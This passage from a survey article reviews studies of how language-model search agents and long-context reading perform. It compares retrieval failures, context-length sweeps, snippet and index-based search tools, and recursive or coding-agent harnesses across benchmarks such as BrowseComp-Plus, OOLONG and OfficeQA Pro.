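The most direct evidence comes from a version in which the agents had to search 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Diehl and Lim compared the answer that the agent submitted at the end of its search with the one from the final call. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 43.6 to 64.8 on the 909 questions where the agent had submitted an answer. The evidence was the same, so the gain must come from how the model answered. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may only be tidier wording, since the score penalizes extra words.

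In the version with supplied paragraphs, 2,758 of the 6,000 answers didn't exactly match the right one. The agent had opened every necessary paragraph for 1,510 of these (55%) and had missed at least one for the other 1,248. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, only 27% of the 1,248 became exact matches, compared with 1% when they repeated it without new paragraphs. The word-overlap score, which is less strict, also reached only 50 out of 100.

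These models also had trouble judging when the evidence was complete. Diehl and Lim let them request up to two more paragraphs on any question, and the models did so on almost half of the questions. Only 49% of those requests were for questions where a necessary paragraph was missing. Reading the extra paragraphs corrected 211 answers and made 83 correct answers wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

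The studies give very different shares of failures in which the model hadn't found the evidence. The figures for WebDetective come from the counts above and equivalent ones for the other models:

| Study | What counts as found | Failures with evidence not found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, six agents | One gold document among the search results | 48% to 64% |
| Wei and colleagues, no checklist | Every necessary passage retrieved | 66% to 69% |
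| Diehl and Lim | Every necessary paragraph opened | 45% |
| Song and colleagues, GPT-5 | Every link, opened or remembered | 29% |
| Song and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch | The same | 49% |
| Song and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | The same | 86% |

Much of the spread comes from how "found" is defined. WebDetective gives a model credit for a fact it never retrieved if it can produce the fact when asked directly. A study of search results would count some of those cases as failures to find. GPT-5 missed 70 questions despite having sufficient knowledge. It was led astray on 52 of them, so on the other 18 it couldn't answer from the pages alone. Counting those 18 as "not found" raises GPT-5's "not found" share from 29% to 47%. The same change raises o3-Pro's from 33% to 59%, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues report.

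Within each study, longer chains make missing evidence more common. For Wei and colleagues' ordinary agent, the share of errors with a passage missing rises from 62% on two-step questions to 81% on four-step ones. In Diehl and Lim's results, that share is 63% and 68% for the two models on MuSiQue, but 8% and 23% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. WebDetective mostly has short chains in which each page leads to the next, whereas an agent on BrowseComp-Plus has to pick its documents out of 100,195.

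The evidence on whether irrelevant paragraphs hurt is mixed. On MuSiQue, Diehl and Lim's models scored about the same whether they read all 20 paragraphs or only the ones they had chosen. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they scored 6 points higher with only their own selection. The much larger gain from the fresh final call suggests that an agent's own earlier reasoning hurts more than irrelevant paragraphs do, at least when there are 20 or fewer of them.

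The models matter too, as the last three rows of the table show. gpt-oss-120b had sufficient knowledge for only 32 of the 200 questions, so its main problem by far was finding the evidence. Tongyi DeepResearch was tested in both WebDetective and the BrowseComp-Plus study, and its shares are fairly close, at 49% and 57%. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Diehl and Lim used two small models from 2025. GPT-4.1, the source of the 93.5% figure, is a larger model and was tested on questions whose clues describe the answer. The difference is likely due in part to small models reading less well, but no model appears in all of these tests.

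It is also unclear how much harder hint-free wording makes the questions, because all of WebDetective's questions are hint-free. Asking the same models the same 200 questions with the route spelled out would measure the difference.

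## How the length of the context affects reading and searching

In Diehl and Lim's tests with supplied paragraphs, the models received at most 20 paragraphs, and removing the irrelevant ones raised their scores by no more than 6 points. People often supply far more text than that, such as a folder of contracts or several years of company reports. A search agent can also accumulate tens of thousands of tokens on its own. If models read worse as the text gets longer, length could explain some of the low scores in search tests.

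### The same task with more text around it

A length sweep directly tests how context length affects a model's performance. Researchers give the model the same kind of task several times, with more text each time, and see how its score changes. Early sweeps used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Strong models now pass this test easily, so newer sweeps use harder tasks.

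Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 tokens to 1 million, each double the one before. The tasks include finding one item in a long conversation, combining facts scattered through a text, tracing links through a graph, picking out the passages that answer a question, and learning to label items from examples. For each task they average the score over the range of lengths:

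average score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Here sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, and ℓ₀ and ℓₙ are the shortest and longest lengths. The formula weights each stretch between two consecutive lengths by the number of tokens it spans, so the average depends mostly on the longest texts. In the average for the whole range, the stretch from 512,000 tokens to 1 million counts for about half, and the stretch from 8,000 to 16,000 counts for less than 1%.

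The table shows overall scores out of 100 for seven of the models.

| Model | Texts up to 128,000 tokens | Texts up to 1 million tokens | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 63.1 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
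| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

These figures understate the effect of length, because one of the three parts of each overall score comes from tests whose length never changes. GPT-5.2's score on the three most basic abilities (finding, combining and tracing) fell from 88.0 to 58.7.

From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the text doubled. Beyond 128,000 they split into two groups. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and 1 million. Others dropped suddenly: GLM-4.7 went from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 66.4 to 54.4. (GPT-4.1 nano had a similar drop in BrowseComp Long Context once the supplied lists passed 128,000 tokens.)

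Some of these drops may occur only because the text didn't fit in the model's context window. When that happens, the harness cuts out the middle, so a model with a 200,000-token window would see only a fifth of a text that is a million tokens long. If the answer was in the missing part, the model couldn't find it, however well it reads. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both overflow and real weakness on long texts.

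Each step of this sweep also changes more than the length. A longer text means a bigger graph to trace in the graph task, more wrong passages in the passage-picking task, and more worked examples, which ought to help, in the labelling task. The results follow this pattern. Over the full range of lengths, GPT-5.2 averaged 98 on learning from examples, while its score on picking out passages fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Across the models, finding an item and picking out passages declined most, and both require searching the prompt. So a model that is given the text still has to find the relevant passage, which is trivial in a short text but can determine the score in a long one.

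### Questions about a growing pile of documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided the overflow problem by testing each model only at lengths it supports. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to write documents from it, so the database contains the right answer to every question. Some questions require a fact from one document, while others require combining several, for instance by counting or adding up. The rest are about something the documents don't contain, and the right response is to say so.

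Roig ran 26 open models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy at the longer length. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points, the smallest loss, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. The only model that improved was Llama 3.2 1B, which did badly at both lengths. Eleven models also ran at 200,000 tokens, where they scored 23.9 points lower on average than at 32,000. GLM 4.7 lost another 26 points between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. A model's accuracy can therefore drop suddenly at a length it officially supports, which makes it unlikely that all the drops in *ATLAS* come from cutting the text.

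When asked about things that weren't in the text, 19 of the 26 models also made up answers more often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The most extreme case was GLM 4.6, which did so 7% of the time at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 72% at 200,000.

For the typical model, most of the loss in accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens came from questions that the documents did answer. Roig argues that the increase in invented answers drives much of the loss, but the rate of invented answers rose by about 2 points on average. Because the overall score works out as a plain average of the three kinds of question, that increase contributes less than 1 point to an average loss of 12.4.

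Qwen3 Coder 480B shows where the points went at the longest length.

| Kind of question | 32,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact from one document | 92.9% | 81.7% | −11.2 |
| Several documents combined | 93.1% | 60.7% | −32.4 |
| Answer not in the documents | 87.8% | 72.4% | −15.4 |
| Overall | 91.2% | 71.7% | −19.5 |

Questions that combine documents account for more than half of the loss, but they also get harder for reasons other than length. To count a supplier's contracts, for example, a model has to find every one, and a pile of documents six times as big probably contains more of them, which gives the model more chances to miss one. The 11-point fall on single-fact questions is a better estimate of the effect of extra text alone, because those questions still need only one document.

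### Harder without getting longer

The opposite experiment keeps the length fixed and makes the task harder in other ways. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter words (roughly 128,000 tokens). The model has to find five consecutive words that are in alphabetical order, a task a short computer program could do instantly.

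The researchers then changed the task but kept the token count the same. The scores are for three models at a high reasoning setting, with 100 lists per version.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run of words in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find five, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
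| Find five, with the near misses grouped around the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

To find the longest run, the model has to check the whole list and remember the best run so far. The near misses are groups of five words that would be in order if two neighboring words in the middle swapped places. When the near misses were scattered around the list, the models lost nearly all their correct answers, but when they were placed next to the answer, the models did as well as without them or better. Jain and Velingker think the near misses grouped next to the answer form a distinctive region that the models can find.

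The result for scattered near misses is a little puzzling, though. A list of 26,000 random words should already contain a few hundred by chance, so it is hard to see why eight more would matter so much. Perhaps the planted ones stand out in some way. When the researchers took the words from real documents instead, scattered near misses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 12 points (61% to 49%) and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. Grouping the decoys around the answer still raised those scores to 93% and 68%.

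A version with shorter words separates length from difficulty most clearly. It fits about 60,000 words into the same 128,000 tokens, so the model has more than twice as many places to check, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. These runs let the model write up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, which is why it started at 92% and not 62%. Token count alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a text is to search.

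GPT-5.4's 30-point gain from the extra room also affects how to read the table. The models in the table could write only 16,000 tokens, and the main cause of failure was running out. Checking thousands of places takes a lot of written reasoning, so some of the low scores reflect how much checking fits within the limit, not how well a model can read. More room doesn't always help. With 64,000 tokens on five lists where it had run out, Claude Opus 4.6 either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

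Sorting random words is very different from answering questions about a report, but it is still useful to compare versions of the sorting task, and each version has a counterpart in ordinary reading. Finding the latest version of a rule is like finding the longest run, because the model has to rule out every other version. When the model is looking for this year's charging policy, last year's is a near miss.

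### Short passages and late positions

The size and position of the relevant passage also matter. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) kept the irrelevant text at about 20,000 tokens and varied the length of the relevant passage. For a question about the position of a genetic variant, the short version is one sentence with the answer. The medium version adds the database query that produced the answer, and the long version also adds the rows that the query returned. They made similar versions for general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and tested seven models.

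With only the gold document in the prompt, the models got nearly all the genetics questions right, whichever version they had. With the irrelevant text around it, the short version did much worse:

| Model, genetics questions | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% |

Position made the difference larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% correctly when the short document came first and 33% when it came near the end. With the long document, its accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. The models mostly did better with early evidence. But Bianchi and colleagues cite other studies that found a preference for the end of the text or worse performance in the middle, so it isn't safe to assume that the beginning is always best.

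Total length can't explain any of this, since it hardly changed and 20,000 tokens is well within what these models accept. The researchers suggest that a longer passage attracts more of the model's attention because it has more relevant words. Repetition may be just as important. In their genetics example, the long version gives the gene and its position in two database rows and in the final sentence, so the model has three chances to find them. The long version also makes up a larger share of the prompt, which the researchers acknowledge they didn't control for. The effect was much weaker on general-knowledge questions, some of which the models could probably answer from memory. All seven models date from before the middle of 2025.

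The finding is a problem for search agents because a search usually returns many short extracts, and the agent cannot control whether the useful one comes first or fortieth.

### What a search puts in the context

When a model searches, its own queries determine how much text it must read. Search previews filled 66% to 85% of the final context in the runs that Liu and colleagues studied. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how much of such text is useful. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with two sets of tools. One agent used ordinary BM25 search, while the other had no retriever and explored the collection with commands that search files for exact strings.

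| Share of the final context | BM25 agent | File-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text from evidence documents | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Text from other documents | 74.4% | 52.0% |
| The agent's own messages and everything else | 15.0% | 37.7% |

About a tenth of each agent's final context came from documents that support the answer, though some of the rest may have supplied leads.

The file-search agent took in 69% of its non-evidence text while searching for its first piece of evidence, compared with 42% for the BM25 agent. The BM25 agent took in most of its non-evidence text afterwards, because every new query returned another batch of extracts whether or not the agent needed them.

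Developers have tried to keep this text out of the context by opening fewer pages, holding it back until the agent asks for it, or cutting each result down to a few sentences.

### Opening fewer pages

Yen and colleagues first compared how existing agents run out of context on BrowseComp, using OpenAI's o3 and a sample of 300 questions. One harness, which adds ten full web pages to the context per search, answered 7% correctly, and most of its failures were context overflows. Another, Search-o1, has a model condense the pages before they enter the context. It answered 48% correctly, and nearly all its failures came from using up the allowed tool calls. Condensing solves the overflow problem but is expensive, because the harness still has to fetch all the pages from each search and pay for a model to read them.

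The researchers' own harness, SLIM, splits the job into three parts:

- A search returns only titles, addresses and a short extract for each result.
- A separate browsing tool opens one page that the agent chooses, and returns the section that best matches what the agent says it is looking for.
- After a set number of turns, the model summarizes the whole history, and the summary replaces it.

At a similar cost, SLIM answered 56% of the questions correctly with o3, 8 points more than Search-o1, and made between a quarter and a sixth as many tool calls. The saving in calls is partly a matter of counting, since the researchers count each page that a harness fetches as a call, and Search-o1 fetches every result automatically. The cost per question, which covers tokens and tool fees, is a fairer measure. With three other models the results on BrowseComp were:

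| Model | Search-o1 | Cost per question | SLIM | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 7.7% | 15.9 cents | 17.3% | 4.9 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.0% | 4.4 cents | 20.0% | 12.5 cents |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 14.3% | 11.1 cents | 19.7% | 8.3 cents |

SLIM performed better and cost less with GLM-4.7 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch. With gpt-oss-120b it performed much better but cost nearly three times as much, so some of that gain may come from the larger budget.

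SLIM also changed the kind of mistakes o3 made. Yen and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 19% in its wrong answers, compared with 47% for Search-o1, and it declined to answer 28% of questions, compared with 4%. But in 31% of all SLIM runs, the right answer appeared somewhere in the trajectory and the agent didn't use it. SLIM got 44% of the questions wrong, so these runs make up about seven in ten of its failures. In some of them, the answer may have appeared only by chance, as a name on an irrelevant page. Even so, a shorter context didn't guarantee that the agent would recognise the answer.

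### Counting documents before reading them

Kim and colleagues went further and let the agent search without receiving any text. Their tool, IndexAct, works on an inverted index, which lists for every word the documents that contain it. The agent names a condition, and the tool creates a set of matching documents and reports only how many it contains. The agent can narrow that set, combine it with another, go back to an earlier one, or rank the documents. It sees text only when it asks to read, and then usually only the words around a match.

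On the invented school's website, an agent might ask for pages containing "camp" and learn that there are 140. It adds "refund" and finds that none of them contain it. It then tries "reimbursement" on the same 140 pages and finds two. Testing both words takes only a handful of tokens, whereas an ordinary search would have returned ten extracts about packing lists.

They compared IndexAct with seven other tools on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, again with GPT-5.4 nano. The table shows six of the eight tools. RARG, the system from *A New Role for Relevance*, uses a retriever to decide the order in which the agent's commands go through the files.

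| Tool | Correct | Evidence documents seen | Average context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 30.5% | 36.5% | 31,243 |
| Embedding search | 48.2% | 54.4% | 24,543 |
| Pi-Serini | 62.7% | 55.4% | 10,835 |
| File search | 63.0% | 43.6% | 30,161 |
| RARG | 69.4% | 57.2% | 27,896 |
| IndexAct | 73.5% | 60.7% | 13,960 |

IndexAct scored 4 points higher than RARG with half the context. But Pi-Serini had the shortest context and scored 11 points lower than IndexAct, while RARG did very well with one of the longest. Across all eight tools, accuracy correlates at 0.69 with the share of evidence seen and at −0.41 with context length. With only eight tools, neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, though both are in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' results for six agents.

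The researchers also tested two changes to IndexAct on a smaller sample of questions. In the first, every search condition returned short extracts along with the count. The agent made fewer calls than with the original tool, saw less of the evidence (52.5% against 63.9%) and scored 70% instead of 74%. The researchers think the extracts led it to answer early. In the second, the tool left out the count, which is only a few tokens long, and reported only whether a set was empty. This version produced the smallest context of the three, but the score dropped to 62% because the agent could no longer tell whether a condition had narrowed the search a lot or hardly at all.

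Returning less text may matter more in bigger collections. When the collection grew from about 100,000 documents to 800,000, with the same 100 questions and evidence, IndexAct's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% and its context hardly grew. The file-search agent used more context, cost more and became less accurate.

### Returning one snippet from each passage

IndexAct relies on the agent to think of the exact words to search for. *CORE* keeps search by meaning and trims the text it returns. A retriever matches best on long passages, because a single sentence often doesn't mention what it is about. But the agent needs only the sentence, and any other text returned stays in its context for the rest of the run.

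The harness first splits every document into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens. For each query, AgentIR, the retriever that also reads the agent's reasoning, picks the 300 closest passages. A second model then compares every token of the query with every token of each passage and scores the passage like this:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the vector for the i-th query token and vⱼ is the vector for the j-th passage token. The formula finds the best match in the passage for each query token and adds up those matches. The harness keeps ten passages, normally at most one from each document.

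To choose a snippet, the harness divides each of the ten passages into about twenty overlapping segments and applies the same formula to each segment, looking for matches only inside it. It then gives the agent the best segment. This step adds little computation because the harness has already compared all the tokens.

With those settings, a snippet is about 100 tokens long, so one query adds roughly 1,000 tokens. That is less than half the length of a full set of previews from the standard BrowseComp-Plus tool, which shows the agent five documents per query instead of ten.

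Cutting documents down to short snippets could easily remove the text the agent needs. Qian and colleagues found that their tool never showed 43% of the supporting passages it had retrieved, and a snippet shows even less text than that tool did. To guard against this, *CORE* lets the agent name a document it has already seen and describe the information it needs. The harness then returns the best-matching passage in that document together with the passage before it, up to about 1,800 tokens. The harness also keeps a record of every snippet it has shown. If a later search finds the same one, the agent gets a short reference to it instead of the text.

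*CORE* reports higher accuracy and evidence recall than two other open harnesses in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, one of which uses a collection of 553 million documents. Shorter results don't account for all of the roughly 17 points that Tongyi DeepResearch gained over basic retrieval on BrowseComp-Plus, because the second model also improves the choice of passages.

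Bianchi and colleagues found that models missed short gold documents, but this doesn't necessarily count against snippets. Their test kept the irrelevant text at 20,000 tokens while shrinking the gold document. *CORE* shrinks the irrelevant results along with the useful ones, so the evidence doesn't become a smaller share of the context.

### How much of the gap is length?

Length can't be the main reason that models do worse when they search. GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus when Chen and colleagues gave it the evidence, although that text was about twice as long as the results of its own searches. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, scores range from 30.5% to 73.5%, even though the average contexts are 11,000 to 31,000 tokens long, no longer than the shortest in Roig's study.

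Length does hurt a searching agent when the agent reaches a limit. In Liu and colleagues' study, Tongyi DeepResearch left some runs unanswered, mostly after its context overflowed, and in about four in ten of those runs it had already found a gold document. A larger context window, or clearing unneeded text from the existing one, could therefore have raised its score by up to 15 points without better searching, and possibly by more if it had used the space to keep searching. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always gave an answer, so the same change would barely have helped it. Length also limits an agent through its budget, because every token in the context costs money again each time the model reads it. An agent with cheaper searches can search more.

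Length matters more when someone supplies the text, but how much depends on the question. If the answer is in one clear passage, ten times as much text may lower the score by only a few points. In Zhu's replay, the models scored 2 to 9 points lower with 300,000 tokens of full pages than with 30,000 tokens of selected passages. If the model has to find every relevant item, or tell the right passage from several similar ones, the loss can be far larger at the same length. For someone deciding whether to paste in a 100,000-token report, the number of passages that could be mistaken for the answer is a better guide than the report's length. None of these studies includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models can probably handle longer texts before length becomes a problem.

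## Searching within a text instead of reading it whole

In most of the tests so far, models did worse when they had to search for text than when someone gave it to them. But that text was usually a few documents that someone had already selected. In a whole archive, nearly everything will be irrelevant to any one question, so the model may do better to search it than to read it from start to finish.

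Between late 2025 and autumn 2026, several groups tested this by comparing how the same model does when a text is in its prompt and when the text is kept outside and the model gets tools for looking into it. The comparison is clean only when the whole text fits in the context window. Some of the papers also report "direct" scores for texts that don't fit, but those scores show only what a model can do with a fragment.

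### A prompt that stays outside the model

In December 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, described a harness that never puts the long text in front of the model. Suppose a parent asks how many of the invented school's newsletters correct a mistake in an earlier one. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The harness stores the whole website as a variable in a Python session, which runs code piece by piece and remembers the results. The model gets the question, the variable's length and its first few lines.
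2. The model writes code to look around, for example to print a sample page or find where each newsletter starts.
3. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it printed.
4. The model writes a loop that cuts out each newsletter and sends it to a second model with a small question: "Does this correct an earlier newsletter?" The loop saves the replies in another variable.
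5. More code counts the yeses, and the model stores the total as its final answer, which ends the run.

The replies in step 4 never enter the main model's context, so the length of the text no longer limits the run. If the harness trims each turn to c tokens and the context window holds K tokens, the main model has room for about K/c turns. With GPT-5's 272,000 tokens and a hypothetical 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns, and each turn can start as many calls to the second model as the loop requires.

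The method is called recursive because the second model can itself be a recursive model that splits its piece further. At a recursion depth of 1, the second model is an ordinary model that answers directly. At depth 0, there is no second model, and the main model can only use code.

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, instead used Codex, OpenAI's existing coding agent, running GPT-5. They saved the text as files and gave Codex their location and the question. Codex can write scripts and run the commands that programmers use to search code, such as listing every line that contains a certain word or printing lines 200 to 240 of a file. The prompt didn't specify which of these to use.

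### Counting is easier with code

Both groups used OOLONG, a set of questions about long lists in which the model must classify the items and then count or compare them. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also ran it in *LongHarness Bench*, using a simple command-line harness called mini-swe-agent. The table adds results for LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code. The dollar figures are average costs per question.

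| Questions | Model | Text in the prompt | Search method | Score when searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0% ($0.14) | Recursive model, depth 1 | 56.0% ($0.43) |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 59.2% ($1.42) | Codex | 71.8% ($0.19) |
| OOLONG | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% ($0.69) | mini-swe-agent | 86% ($0.22) |
| LongBench v2 | GPT-5 | 61.0% ($0.43) | Codex | 61.5% ($0.13) |
| LongBench v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% ($0.53) | mini-swe-agent | 68% ($0.19) |

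Each group picked its own sample of questions, so scores are comparable only within a row. In Cao and colleagues' sample, the OOLONG texts averaged 536,000 tokens. For the longest ones, GPT-5 read overlapping windows of 200,000 tokens and then combined its answers, which helps explain the $1.42 cost.

Searching raised the OOLONG scores by 12 to 22 points. On LongBench v2, where Codex wrote hardly any code, searching made little or no difference to accuracy but cost less than a third as much as putting the text in the prompt.

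One OOLONG question asks which user has the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 pairs of sentences, and the text doesn't include the labels. Codex wrote a script that counted a pair as a contradiction if the second sentence contained words like "no", "not" or "never", checked the results, added more patterns and ran it again. The test is crude because "The boy is asleep" and "The boy is playing football" contradict each other without any of those words. But a script that misses contradictions at about the same rate for every user can still find the one with the most.

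Keyword search doesn't always work this well. On the part of OOLONG that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used, the depth-0 version, which has code but no second model, scored 36%, while direct reading scored 44%. Adding the second model raised the score to 56% because that model could judge the meaning of each item. The test had only 50 questions, so the 12-point gain over direct reading amounts to six questions.

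A harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, asks about pairs of items. Its texts are only 32,000 tokens long, yet GPT-5 scored almost zero when it read them directly. Even a list of 1,000 items has about 500,000 pairs, far too many to check in one reading. The recursive model scored 58% at depth 1 and 76% at depth 3. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode both scored below 7% with the text in a file, so putting it there wasn't enough on this test. The test has only 20 questions, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

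Recursion can also go wrong. GPT-5's median run cost less than reading the text directly, but its average cost was higher because the model struggled for a long time on a few runs. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker programmer, made thousands of calls for basic tasks unless its prompt included a warning. Its OOLONG score fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2. The researchers attribute the drop to syntax errors, which multiply when every sub-call also writes code.

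### Four tasks with different best tools

Pham and colleagues built their own benchmark because every harness scored well on OOLONG and they all scored about the same on LongBench v2. Its four tasks use texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, short enough for a model to read in one go. An answer counts only if it is completely right.

- **Conditions:** Documents describe 160 people, and the model must find the five who meet every condition in a question. Other people meet all but one.
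- **Memos:** Among 700 memos, 15 contradict what the others imply. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another gives her Monday at 9 a.m., while a third puts the course's teacher on Friday afternoon.
- **Tracing:** The model follows an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, where the output of one step can be the input of a later one.
- **Matching:** Among 200 short programs, the model must find every pair that does the same job. Most of the programs are slightly altered copies that do something else.

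These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and costs per question. The ReAct harness here searches by meaning, with an embedding model.

| Task | Read directly | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | ReAct | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 42% ($0.32) | 56% ($1.72) | 32% ($1.40) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Memos | 44% ($1.17) | 100% ($0.58) | 10% ($3.11) | 6% ($2.77) | 92% ($7.23) |
| Tracing | 94% ($0.65) | 88% ($1.02) | 96% ($1.37) | 82% ($0.87) | 76% ($1.47) |
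| Matching | 44% ($0.78) | 42% ($1.34) | 0% ($5.41) | 52% ($2.68) | 2% ($7.86) |
| Average | 60.0% ($0.82) | 68.0% ($0.82) | 40.5% ($2.90) | 43.0% ($1.93) | 53.5% ($4.30) |

Direct reading came first or a close second on three of the four tasks. Every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each task had 50 questions and a 2-point difference is a single question. Searching had its one big win on the memos, where mini-swe-agent copied the facts into a table once and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim. OpenCode ran the same model with similar tools but kept rereading the memos, and it scored 10%.

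The memo result also shows that reading more text needn't cost more. Across all its calls, mini-swe-agent took in nearly six times as many tokens as direct reading but cost half as much. Most of those tokens were text it had already sent in earlier calls, which OpenAI bills at a tenth of the normal price. It also wrote less than a third as much, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

Searching by meaning was the best method for matching programs, because a program's nearest neighbors are good candidates for its partner. It was the worst for the memos, because a memo can look ordinary until someone combines two others. On the matching task, the recursive model used most of its calls to sort programs by purpose, which left it with large groups of near-identical programs and the hard comparisons still to make.

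No search method clearly beat direct reading on the conditions task, perhaps partly because the evidence is often worded differently from the question. For example, the text may mention a "fondness for watermelon" when the question asks who enjoys fruit. One condition holds for at most 16 of the 160 people, so a model that checks it first can ignore everyone else, but the model has to work out which condition that is.

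Models that read long texts badly gained the most from searching. GLM-5.3 averaged 9.5% when it read directly and 42.5% with the mini-swe-agent harness, at about three times the cost. Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5% with OpenCode, at about 21 times the cost. But Kimi K2.6 never scored above 1.5% in any setup, so a harness doesn't substantially help every model.

### When the text doesn't fit

When a text doesn't fit in the context window, a retriever can select passages once, before the model starts, or the model can choose what to read as it goes.

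Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness*, compared the two on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. The first version has 697 documents and about 100 million tokens, and the second has roughly twice as many documents. In their "direct" condition, BM25 fills a 256,000-token window with the best-matching passages, about a quarter of one percent of the first collection. They also ran AA-LCR, a test that supplies the relevant documents for each question, about 99,000 tokens on average, so a model can read them all. These are the scores of GLM-5.3-Flash. (LongHarness is the group's own harness and has no connection with the benchmark of nearly the same name.)

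| Method | OfficeQA Pro, first version | OfficeQA Pro, second version | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 15.8% | 4.4% | 80.0% |
| Recursive model | 45.1% | 38.9% | 56.0% |
| Codex | 46.6% | 42.2% | 77.0% |
| Claude Code | 48.1% | 35.6% | 79.0% |
| LongHarness | 60.2% | 61.1% | 84.0% |

When the relevant documents fit in the prompt, the ordinary harnesses did slightly worse than direct reading, and the recursive model did far worse. When the model had a hundred million tokens to work with, the harnesses got roughly three to four times as many answers right as one round of retrieval. A stronger model didn't fix the retrieval problem. Kimi K3, the best of the eleven models in the direct condition, scored 23.2% on the first version.

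LongHarness itself is mainly a way of taking notes. When the agent reads a useful passage, it saves a statement with a link to the source. If a later document corrects a figure in that statement, the agent replaces the statement. The agent also keeps a separate list of its current conclusions and the gaps it still has to fill, and it uses the gaps to decide what to search for next.

One question asks for the geometric mean of 80 monthly Treasury expenditures. Codex calculated it using 4,100 million dollars for May 1942. It later found the corrected figure of 4,400 million and identified it as a correction, but still submitted its original average. LongHarness also found the correction, and its answer was exactly right.

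The researchers had another model read the failed runs and sort them by the stage at which they went wrong. On the first version, Claude Code and LongHarness both found the evidence they needed for 85% of the questions, and they kept and used it at similar rates (86% and 88%). But when Claude Code used the evidence, it reached an exactly correct answer only 66% of the time, compared with 81% for LongHarness. Most of the difference therefore came from the final calculation, not the search.

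Without its two lists of notes, LongHarness still scored 55.6% and 53.3% on the two versions, well ahead of the other harnesses. More than half of its lead must therefore come from something else, perhaps its purpose-built tools for searching, reading and arithmetic. The researchers report turns but not dollar costs. From the first version to the second, the median run grew from 21 turns to 116 for Claude Code and from 22 to 30 for LongHarness.

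### Searching 100,000 files with ordinary commands

Cao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, with each of the collection's 100,000 web pages saved as a file. GPT-5 scored 72.5% when it searched with an embedding model and 88.5% when it ran as Codex without a retriever. The Codex runs cost about three times as much ($0.70 per question against $0.24). The model and the collection were the same in both setups, so the difference came from the tools.

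Adding a retriever to Codex lowered its score, to 78.5% with BM25 and 84.0% with the embedding model. With a retriever, Codex ran 8 to 10 searches of its own per question instead of 15, and the researchers suspect that the retriever replaced better search habits. The evidence that BM25 hurt performance is fairly strong, but the evidence is weaker for the embedding model, because in a side test on 100 questions Codex scored 90% with it and 89% without.

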